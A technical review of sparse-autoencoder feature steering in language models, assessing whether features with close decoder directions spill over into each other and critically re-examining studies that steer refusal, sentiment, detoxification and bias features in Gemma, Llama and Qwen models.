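If overlap causes spillover, a steered feature's neighbours should change more than distant features matched for activation frequency, and the difference should grow with cosine similarity. Without this matching, the difference might only reflect how common the features are, because common features can change a lot after edits to many different features. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much feature activations change after any edit of that size.

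Experiments need to control for how often features activate together, especially when they measure generated text. Close neighbours often activate together, so a neighbour might become more active because the model has started writing about a related topic, even if the overlap between their decoder directions has no effect. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. Experimenters should therefore be able to compare near and distant features that activate with the edited feature equally often.

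Much of this would take little compute. Re-encoding at the edited layer requires only the dictionary's weights and stored activations from ordinary text, with no steered runs of the model. For generated text, Chalnev and colleagues have already measured the changes for every pair of features in one dictionary, so a first version of the plot would need only the cosine similarities and the matching.

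Measuring how much other features change requires making the edits, because correlations from ordinary text can miss the effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering single features changed many unrelated concepts, even with the best autoencoder design tested. Earlier correlational analyses had shown little sign of this interference. The study measured effects on concepts rather than on other features in the dictionary, so it doesn't show whether close neighbours were affected more.

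## Are features with many close neighbours easier to steer, and do the neighbours cause it?

In a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours needed a weaker push to make the model refuse requests in most of the dictionaries they tested. They suggest that steering such a feature also activates its neighbours, which help to produce the refusal. But these features might simply point further towards refusal, and the evidence fits that explanation about as well.

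### Steering cost

Khan and colleagues define a feature's steering cost as the smallest strength that raises the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

$B(\alpha, f)$ is the share of 100 prompts that the model refuses when feature $f$ is steered at strength $\alpha$, and $B(0)$ is the share it refuses without steering. The prompts come from SALADBench, a collection of safety-related requests. The strengths tried were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, so the cost is always one of these values. If the model refuses 30 prompts unsteered, 36 at strength 2 and 43 at strength 3, the cost is 3, although about 2.6 might have been enough. If a feature falls short at 20, we know only that its cost is above 20.

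The features are the refusal-related ones described earlier, between 75 and 300 per dictionary. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus Qwen3-8B.

These steering measurements are comparable only within a layer. Khan and colleagues note that the push scales with the typical length of the activation vectors, which was about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B but 188 at layer 24. The length varies even more between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports mean lengths of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model, and sets its steering strengths accordingly.

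The refusal rate is also a rough measure. Khan and colleagues first removed broken outputs, such as a single repeated token, which made up about 24% of the data at layer 20. A classifier then searched the remaining answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Compared with an independent judge on 160 answers, it wrongly flagged only one answer but found just 57.5% of the refusals, mostly missing those without a stock phrase. At that rate, a measured rise of 10 points would correspond to a real rise of about 17.

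The classifier did much worse at high strengths. The test included ten refusals and ten other answers at each strength, and at strength 20 the classifier matched the judge's label on only half of them. It gave only one false alarm in the whole test, so it detected at most one of the ten refusals at strength 20. Some features that seemed never to reach the threshold may therefore have reached it.

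Khan and colleagues argue that these errors make the measured costs too high and the measured correlations too weak. That is likely if the errors are unrelated to crowding. But if crowded features tend to produce stock refusals and isolated features softer ones, the errors would exaggerate the advantage of crowded features.

### How strongly crowding predicts cost

The table gives the rank correlation between crowding (here, mean similarity to the 50 nearest neighbours) and the logarithm of the cost. A negative value means crowded features tended to be easier to steer. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features unless marked otherwise.

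| Model and layer | Features | Never reached threshold | Correlation, all features | Correlation, only those that reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 (65,536 features) | 100 | 11 | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 100 | not given | −0.149 | −0.125 |
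| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 113 | 15 | 0.275 | about 0.01 |

The result for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 is the strongest, and it barely depends on how we treat the two features that never reached the threshold. The treatment matters much more at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where including the 27 such features weakens the correlation from −0.512 to −0.222.

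If crowding makes features easier to steer, the features that failed should be the most isolated. To check this, we can estimate the correlation we would see if they were exactly as crowded as the rest. It is about −0.27 at layer 22 and about −0.22 at layer 20 with the narrower dictionary. Both are close to the actual figures, so the failed features were apparently no more isolated than the others. By the same estimate, they appear to have been more isolated in the wider dictionary and at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B.

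In Qwen3-8B, the features that couldn't be steered were more crowded than the rest. Among the 98 that could, crowding had no relationship with how hard they were to steer. Khan and colleagues describe this as geometry predicting whether a feature can be steered at all, but choosing crowded features would have made failure more likely, not less. They attribute the difference partly to BatchTopK, a training method that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. But the Llama dictionaries also use BatchTopK, and crowded features were slightly easier to steer there, so BatchTopK can't be the whole explanation.

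The lack of a relationship at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B is hard to interpret. Activation vectors are much longer there, so steering at the same strength setting pushed the activations about 2.5 times as far as at layer 22, and the model's text broke down. Khan and colleagues excluded this layer from their main analysis. Weaker steering might have revealed a relationship.

### A useful ranking can still give poor predictions

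Khan and colleagues also tried to predict the logarithm of the cost from three measures: crowding, the highest similarity with any other feature, and co-activation. They scored the predictions on features left out of training, using cross-validated $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In four of the five Gemma conditions they report, $R^2$ was between −0.005 and 0.068. In the fifth, layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, it was −0.698.

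Predictions can rank features correctly even when the predicted values are far off. Suppose the true values for three features are 2, 3 and 5, and we predict 6, 7 and 8. The order is correct, but guessing the average, 3.3, would have been closer for every feature. Rank correlation uses only the order, whereas $R^2$ also penalises errors in size.

Khan and colleagues attribute the low $R^2$ to the small number of possible costs. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with the narrower dictionary, 23 features had a cost of 2, 39 had a cost of 3, 25 had a cost of 5 and one had a cost of 10. But the rank correlations use the same coarse costs, so this can't explain why the two measures disagree. They hardly disagree in this case, since the rank correlation was −0.288, which squares to 0.083, and the $R^2$ was 0.068. The gap is much larger in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where the rank correlation was −0.546,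 which squares to about 0.30, and the $R^2$ was only 0.025.

That gap probably has other causes. The regression estimated the scale of the relationship from a few dozen features, and the relationship may not be linear. A few high-cost features also affect squared errors much more than they affect ranks, and in this condition the mean cost was 4.25 while the median was 3.

Crowding may still help in deciding which features to try first. Khan and colleagues counted features with a cost of 3 or less as easy. Given one easy and one hard feature picked at random, their measures would rank the easy one first about 82% of the time in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, but only 61% in Gemma-2-2B at the same layer. The measures add little to choosing the strength in Gemma-2-2B, because trying 3 first would be at most one step off for nearly every feature that can be steered.

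### The recruitment explanation

Steering a feature also moves the model's activity along its neighbours' directions. Khan and colleagues argue that if a neighbour also promotes refusal, it adds to the effect, so the feature needs a smaller push than an isolated one.

To test this, they averaged the decoder directions of the selected features to get what they called the refusal direction, then measured how closely each feature's 50 nearest neighbours aligned with it. The mean cosine similarity was 0.129 for the neighbours of easy features and 0.038 for the neighbours of hard features. Across 73 features, the correlation between neighbour alignment and cost was −0.450.

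The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the neighbours cause it. Steering adds only $\alpha d_f$ to the residual stream. If we deleted all of $f$'s neighbours from the dictionary, $f$ would become an isolated feature, but steering it would produce exactly the same text. Having many close neighbours can therefore only be a sign of something else that makes a feature easier to steer, either in the direction $d_f$ or in how the model responds to it.

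Counting the neighbours' contribution separately can also mean counting the same push twice. Suppose the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, the steered feature is $d_f = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a neighbour $g$ points exactly towards refusal. Steering $f$ by 5 moves the activity 3 units towards refusal. These are the same 3 units that it moves along $g$, so the neighbour doesn't make the push any larger.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the general formula for small edits. Let $F$ be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let $\gamma$ be its average gradient over a set of prompts. Steering then changes $F$ by approximately

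$$\alpha \, (d_f \cdot \gamma)$$

The estimate has no term for other features in the dictionary. Guo and colleagues tested it on four combinations of model and dictionary, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and found that it closely tracked the effect of small steering steps but became less reliable for larger ones.

A weaker form of recruitment is still possible. Later layers may contain components that detect concepts close to $f$, and a strong push along $d_f$could activate several of them at once. The neighbours would then indicate where the model is sensitive. Because this sensitivity would be a property of the model, we would have to test for it in the model's later layers or output.

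### A crowded feature might simply point towards refusal

The simpler explanation is that crowded features in this sample are themselves more closely aligned with refusal. Feature splitting could easily cause this, since the narrow features split from a broad refusal concept would share its direction and be close neighbours. A feature for some incidental property of harmful prompts might have few neighbours and little effect on refusal.

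This would also produce the difference in neighbour alignment. Suppose $f$ has cosine similarity $a$ with the refusal direction, and a neighbour has similarity $c$ with $f$. If the rest of the neighbour's direction is orthogonal to the refusal direction, the neighbour's similarity with the refusal direction is $ac$. A feature with $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.26$ would have neighbours at 0.13, and one with $a = 0.25$ and $c = 0.15$ would have neighbours at about 0.04. These made-up values almost exactly match the measured averages, even though the neighbours contribute nothing to the steering in this example.

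Averaging the selected features makes the problem worse. If 30 of 100 selected features form a tight cluster about weapons, the average will lean towards weapons. Those features and their neighbours will then align with the supposed refusal direction whether or not they make the model refuse. Alignment with the average can therefore partly measure crowding. In both conditions with 73 successful features, plain crowding also correlated more strongly with cost (−0.512 and −0.546) than neighbour alignment did (−0.450). If refusal-promoting neighbours were responsible, we might expect neighbour alignment to correlate more strongly, since it takes account of refusal, but the difference is too small to rule out that explanation.

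Khan and colleagues report no control for a feature's own alignment with refusal. The closest they come is measuring how much each feature in the wider Gemma-2-2B dictionary changed the refusal rate at strength 1. This change had a correlation of −0.339 with cost, compared with −0.435 for crowding. But it is a very noisy measure of a feature's own effect on refusal, because few features would have much effect at that strength and rewording the prompts in pilot runs already changed the refusal rate by 3 to 4 points. The researchers also did not test whether crowding still predicts cost among features with similar effects at strength 1.

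A third possibility is that isolated features are less likely to correspond to anything the model uses. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M with three random seeds. They called a feature stable if both other dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. Crowded features were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to arrange the features. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could use crowding to identify the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency.

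A stable feature might match one in another dictionary only because its region is crowded, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features responded to the same tokens. They usually did, with a median correlation of 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. If isolated features are more often accidents of training, their directions may have less effect on the model, which would make them harder to steer. Lim and colleagues did not test steering, and Khan and colleagues had already removed features with almost no effect on the output, though their filter was lenient, since all 300 selected Llama features passed it.

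### How to separate the explanations

A good control needs a refusal direction that doesn't come from the dictionary. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) computes one with a standard method, subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this vector induces refusal, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful requests. An experimenter could measure each feature's cosine similarity with this vector, then test whether crowding still predicts how easy features are to steer among those with similar values. If it doesn't, the features' own alignment with the refusal direction is enough to explain the result.

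If the correlation with crowding remains, it would be harder to interpret, because a feature could promote refusal strongly despite having a low cosine similarity with one refusal vector. Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors by two other methods and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 between the different vectors, yet the vectors worked through largely the same connections in later layers.

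Using the gradient avoids this problem. For each feature, the experimenter could calculate $d_f \cdot \gamma$, taking $F$ to be the log-probability that the answer begins with a refusal. This measures the feature's whole effect for a small push, including any part that passes through components near its neighbours. If two features have the same value but the crowded one still reaches the threshold at a lower strength, there must be an effect at larger strengths that the gradient doesn't measure, perhaps several components switching on together.

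We could also alter the push directly by splitting $d_f$ into a part along the refusal vector and a remainder, then removing from the remainder whatever lies along the neighbours' directions. If the feature's own alignment with refusal explains why it is easy to steer, the altered vector should work almost as well as the original. If the model depends on being pushed towards the neighbours' specific concepts, the altered vector should work noticeably worse. Because any change to $d_f$ might weaken it, we should also test the effect of instead removing an equally long piece unrelated to the neighbours.

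Features also need to be compared with random directions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature reduced refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, while the chosen refusal feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. A feature may therefore be hard to steer partly because it has to overcome the damage that any large push does to refusal. Khan and colleagues checked their correlations by shuffling the features' measurements and by leaving out one measure at a time, but neither check measures the effect of an equally strong random push.

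In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) deliberately included neighbours when steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with many features at once. They replaced some of the lower-ranked features with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones, and gave less similar neighbours less weight. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, across three tasks and four ways of ranking features, by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

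This suggests that neighbours often promote the same behaviour, as recruitment would require. But Liu and colleagues took the neighbours only from features that already ranked fairly high for the task, and they added each neighbour's direction to the steering vector, whereas steering a single feature adds only its own direction. Overlapping directions also add up to a longer vector than perpendicular ones, so some of the gain may come from stronger steering.

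Their results also show why a trained probe could be a poor control. The direction that best separates two kinds of text may not change what the model does. On a task where Gemma-2-2B had to choose between its own knowledge and the text it was given, steering with a probe's direction succeeded 42% of the time, barely more than the 41% without steering. Steering with the difference between average activations, the same kind of vector that Cheng and colleagues use, succeeded 60% of the time.

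### Comparison with Duan's result for Gemma-2-2B

In Duan's study of Gemma-2-2B, crowding only weakly predicted how many other features changed (0.172). Khan and colleagues found a correlation that was not much stronger, −0.206, for all features at layer 20 with a dictionary of the same width. The stronger correlations of −0.512 and −0.546 come from a different layer and a different model.

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the strength of the relationship:

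- Layer. Duan steered at layer 12 and measured other features at layer 16, while Khan and colleagues steered at layers 20 to 24.
- Features. Duan sampled features by how often they fire, so most of them probably have nothing to do with refusal. Khan and colleagues' sample contains only features linked to harmful prompts, whose neighbours are more likely to share an effect on refusal.
- Edit. Duan's pushes hardly changed the model's predictions, whereas Khan and colleagues increased the push until the model's behaviour changed.
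- Outcome. Duan counted changes in other features, whereas Khan and colleagues measured one change in what the model wrote.

In Duan's study, crowding was somewhat better at predicting whether an edit changes the next-token scores in the same direction across passages, with a correlation of 0.306. This consistency is a little closer to what Khan and colleagues measured, because a feature has to shift the model's responses to many prompts in the same direction to raise the refusal rate.

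If steering a feature recruits its neighbours, features with many close neighbours should be easy to steer, and steering them should change many other features. But both could also be true of a feature with a strong effect of its own, so we couldn't tell which explanation is right even from a strong correlation in Duan's study.

Khan and colleagues left off-target effects to later work. They propose testing each feature at the minimum strength needed to steer it and at a fixed strength of 1, using benchmarks such as GPQA (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The two tests could give opposite results. A crowded feature might do more damage than an isolated one at equal strength, but less at minimum strength, because it needs less strength to steer.

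## Do features that lie close together change the model's output in the same way?

Recruitment could explain easy steering only if neighbouring features promote the same behaviour. Features with similar decoder directions often have related effects on the output, but a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee this. The layers after the edit can amplify either what two neighbours share or how they differ, and which one they amplify can vary from text to text.

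### How later layers change the angle

For a small edit, the change in the output is roughly proportional to the push. Let $J$ be the matrix of output sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one next-token score per unit of change in one number of the residual-stream vector. Steering feature $f$ by $\alpha$ then changes the scores by about $\alpha J d_f$, and the cosine similarity between the effects of $f$ and a neighbour $g$ is

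$$\frac{(J d_f) \cdot (J d_g)}{\|J d_f\| \, \|J d_g\|}$$

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* uses this quantity to compare two features' effects on the output, and notes that it can differ from the similarity of their decoder directions. For example, suppose the output has only two scores and the decoder directions are $d_f = (1, 0)$ and $d_g = (0.8, 0.6)$, which have a similarity of 0.8.

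| What $J$ does | Effect of $f$ | Effect of $g$ | Cosine of the effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves both axes alone | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Stretches the second axis fivefold | (1, 0) | (0.8, 3) | 0.26 |
| Stretches the first axis fivefold | (5, 0) | (4, 0.6) | 0.99 |

When the model is most sensitive to the second axis, which only $g$ uses, the two features have mostly different effects, and $g$'s effect is about three times as large. When the model is most sensitive to the first axis, which both features use, their effects point in almost the same direction.

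Effects can even point in opposite directions. Multiplying out the squared lengths gives

$$(J d_f) \cdot (J d_g) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\|J(d_f + d_g)\|^2 - \|J(d_f - d_g)\|^2\right)$$

The neighbours share a component along $d_f + d_g$ and differ along $d_f - d_g$. If both directions have length 1 and a similarity of $c$, their effects on the output become perpendicular when the model is $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1-c)}$ times as sensitive, per unit of length, to the difference as to the shared part. At higher ratios, the effects oppose each other. This threshold is 3 for a similarity of 0.8 and about 6 for 0.95, so the effects of near-duplicates are hard to separate. It is only 1.5 for 0.392, the average highest similarity that Khan and colleagues found in the narrower Gemma-2-2B dictionary.

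The day features from the earlier example have a similarity of 0.5, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. After "The day after Monday is", a model has to distinguish between the days, because each day leads to a different answer. After "The shop is closed on", the part that all the days share may matter more. The two features could therefore have different effects in the first text and similar effects in the second.

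The effect of ablation also depends on when the features are active. Ablating $f$ on an input $x$ changes the scores by about $-z_f(x) J d_f$, which is zero wherever $f$ is off. If $J$ were the same on every input, the similarity of two ablations across many inputs would be the cosine of $J d_f$ and $J d_g$ times the similarity of the two features' activations.

Features that write almost the same vector can still have different effects when ablated. Zhang and Wang found features for "the" and for possessives that have a decoder similarity of 0.74 but rarely fire together. Based on how often they fired, their activation similarity would be about 0.05 if all their activations were equally strong, so the two ablations could be no more similar than that. Steering with either feature could still have nearly the same effect. Features can therefore be redundant for steering without being redundant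 for ablation, although Zhang and Wang maintain that decoder similarity "directly measures semantic redundancy".

Real models seem to respond very unevenly to changes of the same size. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* flagged features whose decoder direction favours a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "freezer" and "cold". The researchers paired each flagged feature with an unflagged one from the same layer that was active at the same position and wrote a vector of the same length. They ablated 100 flagged features per layer, along with their partners, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

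The flagged feature changed the measured token's score more than its partner did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. This comparison favours the flagged features, because the researchers chose them for their influence on particular tokens and measured only one token's score. The partners may have changed other tokens' scores. The researchers also did not choose the partners for their closeness to the flagged features, so the result shows that direction matters but not how much neighbours' effects differ.

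### Adding neighbours to the steering vector

The most direct evidence for shared effects comes from Liu and colleagues' experiment with adding neighbours to a steering vector. They reasoned that if one concept has split into several features, a ranking might pick up some of them and miss others that steer just as well. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by how differently they behave on examples of wanted and unwanted output. If the vector is to contain $k$ features, keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
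2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature and add its nearest neighbours from the pool, by cosine similarity.
3. Move down the ranking and repeat until there are $k$ features in total.
4. Add up their decoder directions, each multiplied by the feature's average activation, and subtract those associated with unwanted output. Multiply each neighbour's contribution again by its highest similarity with any core feature.

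Liu and colleagues ranked features in four ways, by average activation, by frequency of activation, by both together, and by mutual information (how much a feature's activation reveals about the behaviour). They used three tasks. In the knowledge task, the model had to answer from a supplied text that contradicted what it had learned in training. In the sentiment task, it had to continue a film review positively, and in the detoxification task, it had to avoid toxic continuations.

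The table shows the average gain in success rate over taking the top $k$ features, in percentage points, with the range across the four rankings in brackets.

| Model | Knowledge | Sentiment | Detoxification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.2 (0.1 to 1.8) | 1.9 (1.3 to 3.0) | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.2) | 1.0 (0.6 to 2.0) | 1.3 (0.0 to 4.2) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.6) | 1.5 (−0.2 to 2.8) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.9) |

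For the two smaller models, 17 of the 24 gains were significant at a lenient cutoff of 0.1, when chance alone would produce two or three. The gains are real on the whole, but many are about one point. Without two unusually large detoxification results, the average gain for these models falls from 1.4 points to 1.2.

The larger of the two is a rise from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, using the ranking by average activation. The paper's text attributes this rise to the mutual-information ranking, but its results table does not. Success is also hardest to interpret in this setting. Liu and colleagues report that with more features, the same ranking made the model produce meaningless text, which counted as non-toxic, so they limited the vector to 100 features. Their fluency score hardly changed when they added neighbours, which suggests that the text had not become meaningless, but a slightly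 stronger intervention might also have raised the success rate.

To find out whether similarity was responsible, they compared several ways of choosing features for detoxification in Gemma-2-2B. These are the success rates averaged over the four rankings:

| Features in the steering vector | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Top $k$ by rank | 68.6% |
| Core features only | 65.7% |
| Core features plus random ones from the pool | 66.4% |
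| Ten times as many features | 66.5% |
| Core features plus neighbours | 69.9% |

Neighbours did better than random features from the same pool under every ranking, by 2.0 to 6.1 points. This is the important comparison because both groups had passed the initial ranking, so passing it doesn't by itself explain the neighbours' advantage.

But the two vectors may have differed in strength. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they also weighted the random features by their similarity to the core. If they did, those features would have had very little weight, leaving the vector close to the core features alone. The similar scores for these two conditions, 66.4% and 65.7%, fit that possibility. If they didn't weight the random features this way, the neighbours differed from them in both similarity and weighting. A better control would give random features the same weights as the neighbours and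 scale both vectors to the same length.

Inconsistencies in the paper's other results make this hard to settle. Choosing the top $k$ features for this task averages 72.9% in the main results but 68.6% in the comparison above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The results of a separate test of the similarity weighting are labelled as Gemma-2-2B's, but most of the numbers are identical to those for Llama-2-7B in the main table.

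Many of the neighbours were also not very close. For five core features in Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues list ten neighbours, with similarities from 0.18 to 0.54. The most similar pair was a feature about differing perspectives in relationships and one about women's health at work. A feature for anger and its neighbour for profanity, which look far more relevant to toxicity, had a similarity of only 0.20. This is still above chance, but the search covered only the pool, so the closest features in the full dictionary may have been left out of the vector.

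Liu and colleagues also claim that similarity correlates with steering effectiveness. They trained a probe for each behaviour and found that the highest-ranked features tended to have the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. However, they used a feature's rank as a proxy for its effectiveness, and they argue elsewhere that rank is an unreliable guide. They show that replacing half of the top 100 features with random ones from slightly further down the ranking sometimes improved steering.

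*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares features with known target directions. Ablating a feature tended to have a more specific effect when its decoder direction was closer to the target, with a correlation of 0.657 across two autoencoders. Similarity accounted for about 43% of the variation in specificity, although part of this could reflect a difference between the two autoencoders.

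Some features had no specific effect even though their decoder directions were in the right place. The proposed explanation is that such a feature is almost never active because competing features activate instead. Ablating an inactive feature removes nothing, even if its direction might be useful for steering.

### One feature can have different effects in different contexts

If nearby directions reliably had similar effects, we would expect a single direction to have a consistent effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features for layer 12, trained with ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant that trains nested dictionaries of different sizes together.

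They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the next-token scores changed relative to a run on the unablated reconstruction. Both runs omitted the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so it could not affect the comparison. Ablating a feature always shifted the activations along the same line, so any variation in the direction of the effect had to arise in later layers. They scaled each effect to length 1 and sorted features by the pattern their effects formed.

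The table covers features that Hoang and colleagues associated with facts about which country a city is in, and that had at least eight usable contexts. The ReLU dictionary had 7,715 of these features, the TopK dictionary had 1,167 and the Matryoshka dictionary had 1,750.

| Pattern of effects | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One line, with effects pointing both ways | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
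| Several distinct directions | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Spread over a few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No pattern fitted | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features had effects that followed one direction. Ablating a feature for France might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and change the expected language or grammar in another.

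Hoang and colleagues also studied features that were active whenever the model carried out an operation on its prompt, such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. Of 239 such cases, three followed one direction, three stayed within a few dimensions, 74 were diffuse and 159 fitted no pattern. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different scores each time.

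Some of these features were nevertheless essential, so a feature can matter to the output without having a fixed effect on it. In a task where the model had to match trigger words to labels, ablating nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that were about equally active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

The cutoff for "one shared direction" is strict, which makes the pattern look rarer. The average cosine similarity between pairs of effects had to be at least 0.8, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.89 between a typical effect and the average effect. Even the groups that Duan predicted to be most stable, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, averaged less than this on a similar measure. A feature can miss the cutoff and still push the output in a roughly consistent direction.

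The results also depend on which features were chosen. The method for finding country-related features selected 12,900, about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, and many of these probably have little to do with countries. Hoang and colleagues used only one layer of one model.

They ablated the same feature in different contexts and didn't compare neighbours in the same context. Within one context, two neighbours pass through the same later layers, so their effects could remain similar even if both change between contexts. The result therefore shows that a direction doesn't have a fixed effect, but it doesn't show that neighbours have different effects. To test that, we would have to edit each neighbour separately in the same context and compare the changes in the scores.

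### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the model's input, from output features, which influence its output. To tell the two apart, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into next-token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if no other layers intervened.

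The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. They used the output score to filter features for steering. To compute it, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model then ranked highest. The score is the rise in that token's probability, adjusted for its rank.

Among 100 features scored from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of each model typically had high input scores and output scores close to zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

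A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had "primary" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read the word "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

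Even features that score high on both can make the model produce something related to their concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering with a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses". Arad and colleagues found this was typical of features with high input scores, which tended to promote words that often appear alongside their top token. Two neighbours that respond to similar words might therefore promote quite different continuations.

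Early and late layers also differ in Llama 3.1 8B, although the details depend on the model. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read input tokens and to score output tokens, so an early feature's token list can easily match the words that activate it. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* found that almost no early features in Llama had decoder directions that favoured a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did at the final layer. Encoder directions often matched coherent groups of input tokens in early layers, but almost never did after the first third of the model.

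Cosine similarity may therefore predict shared output effects better in late layers, where fewer layers remain to process the edited vector. In early layers, close directions may mean only that two features represent similar input, which later layers can use for different purposes. Arad and colleagues didn't compare the scores of neighbouring features, so this remains a prediction. Their output score also misses effects outside the 20 listed tokens, such as a change in tone.

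### Related labels and off-target effects

When steering a feature changes a model's answers on a related topic, the change can look like spillover between neighbouring features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured such changes in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features, mostly about social bias and politics, from a dictionary of 34 million features for that model. They steered one feature at a time and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge. Knowledge scores did not fall much at steering strengths from −5 to 5, so the researchers looked for side effects within that range.

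Increasing the steering strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigration changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

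The off-target effects were not always harmful. A neutrality feature and a multiple-perspectives feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, though the neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test.

None of this shows that neighbours have similar effects, because Anthropic didn't report how close the features' decoder directions were. Gender bias and age bias are related topics, but their features could be nearly perpendicular. The researchers chose features by the texts that activated them, and the immigration feature responded to the narrow idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers. It may be an input feature that detects this idea without making the model more likely to agree with it.

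The link between abortion and immigration also appears without any feature editing. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024), the researchers told the model what view to take on abortion. It gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, and 51.5% of the time when told to oppose abortion in general. The trend was uneven, since the figure was 40.9% when the model was told to strongly support abortion rights. Still, the model evidently associates the two issues, perhaps because people's opinions on them often go together in its training data. Steering could activate that association in later layers even if the two features' directions did not overlap.

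A bias score can also change for reasons unrelated to bias. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* studies steering against stereotypes in general, rather than autoencoder features specifically. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. This difference was not visible in the overall score.

Anthropic's researchers could still use their experiment to test whether closeness matters. They have already measured how each of the 29 features affects the answers to the same set of questions. They would only need to compute the cosine similarity of each of the 406 pairs and check whether features with closer directions changed the answers in more similar ways.

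## Can an edit be kept to the intended concept?

An edit can spill over to other concepts, but it can also be incomplete. If several features carry the same concept, ablating one leaves part of the concept in place. Researchers have tried editing groups of features, correcting the edit, building steering vectors from measured effects, and training dictionaries with less overlap. Each has improved some measure, but there is little evidence so far that any makes edits much more selective.

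### When ablation leaves the concept in place

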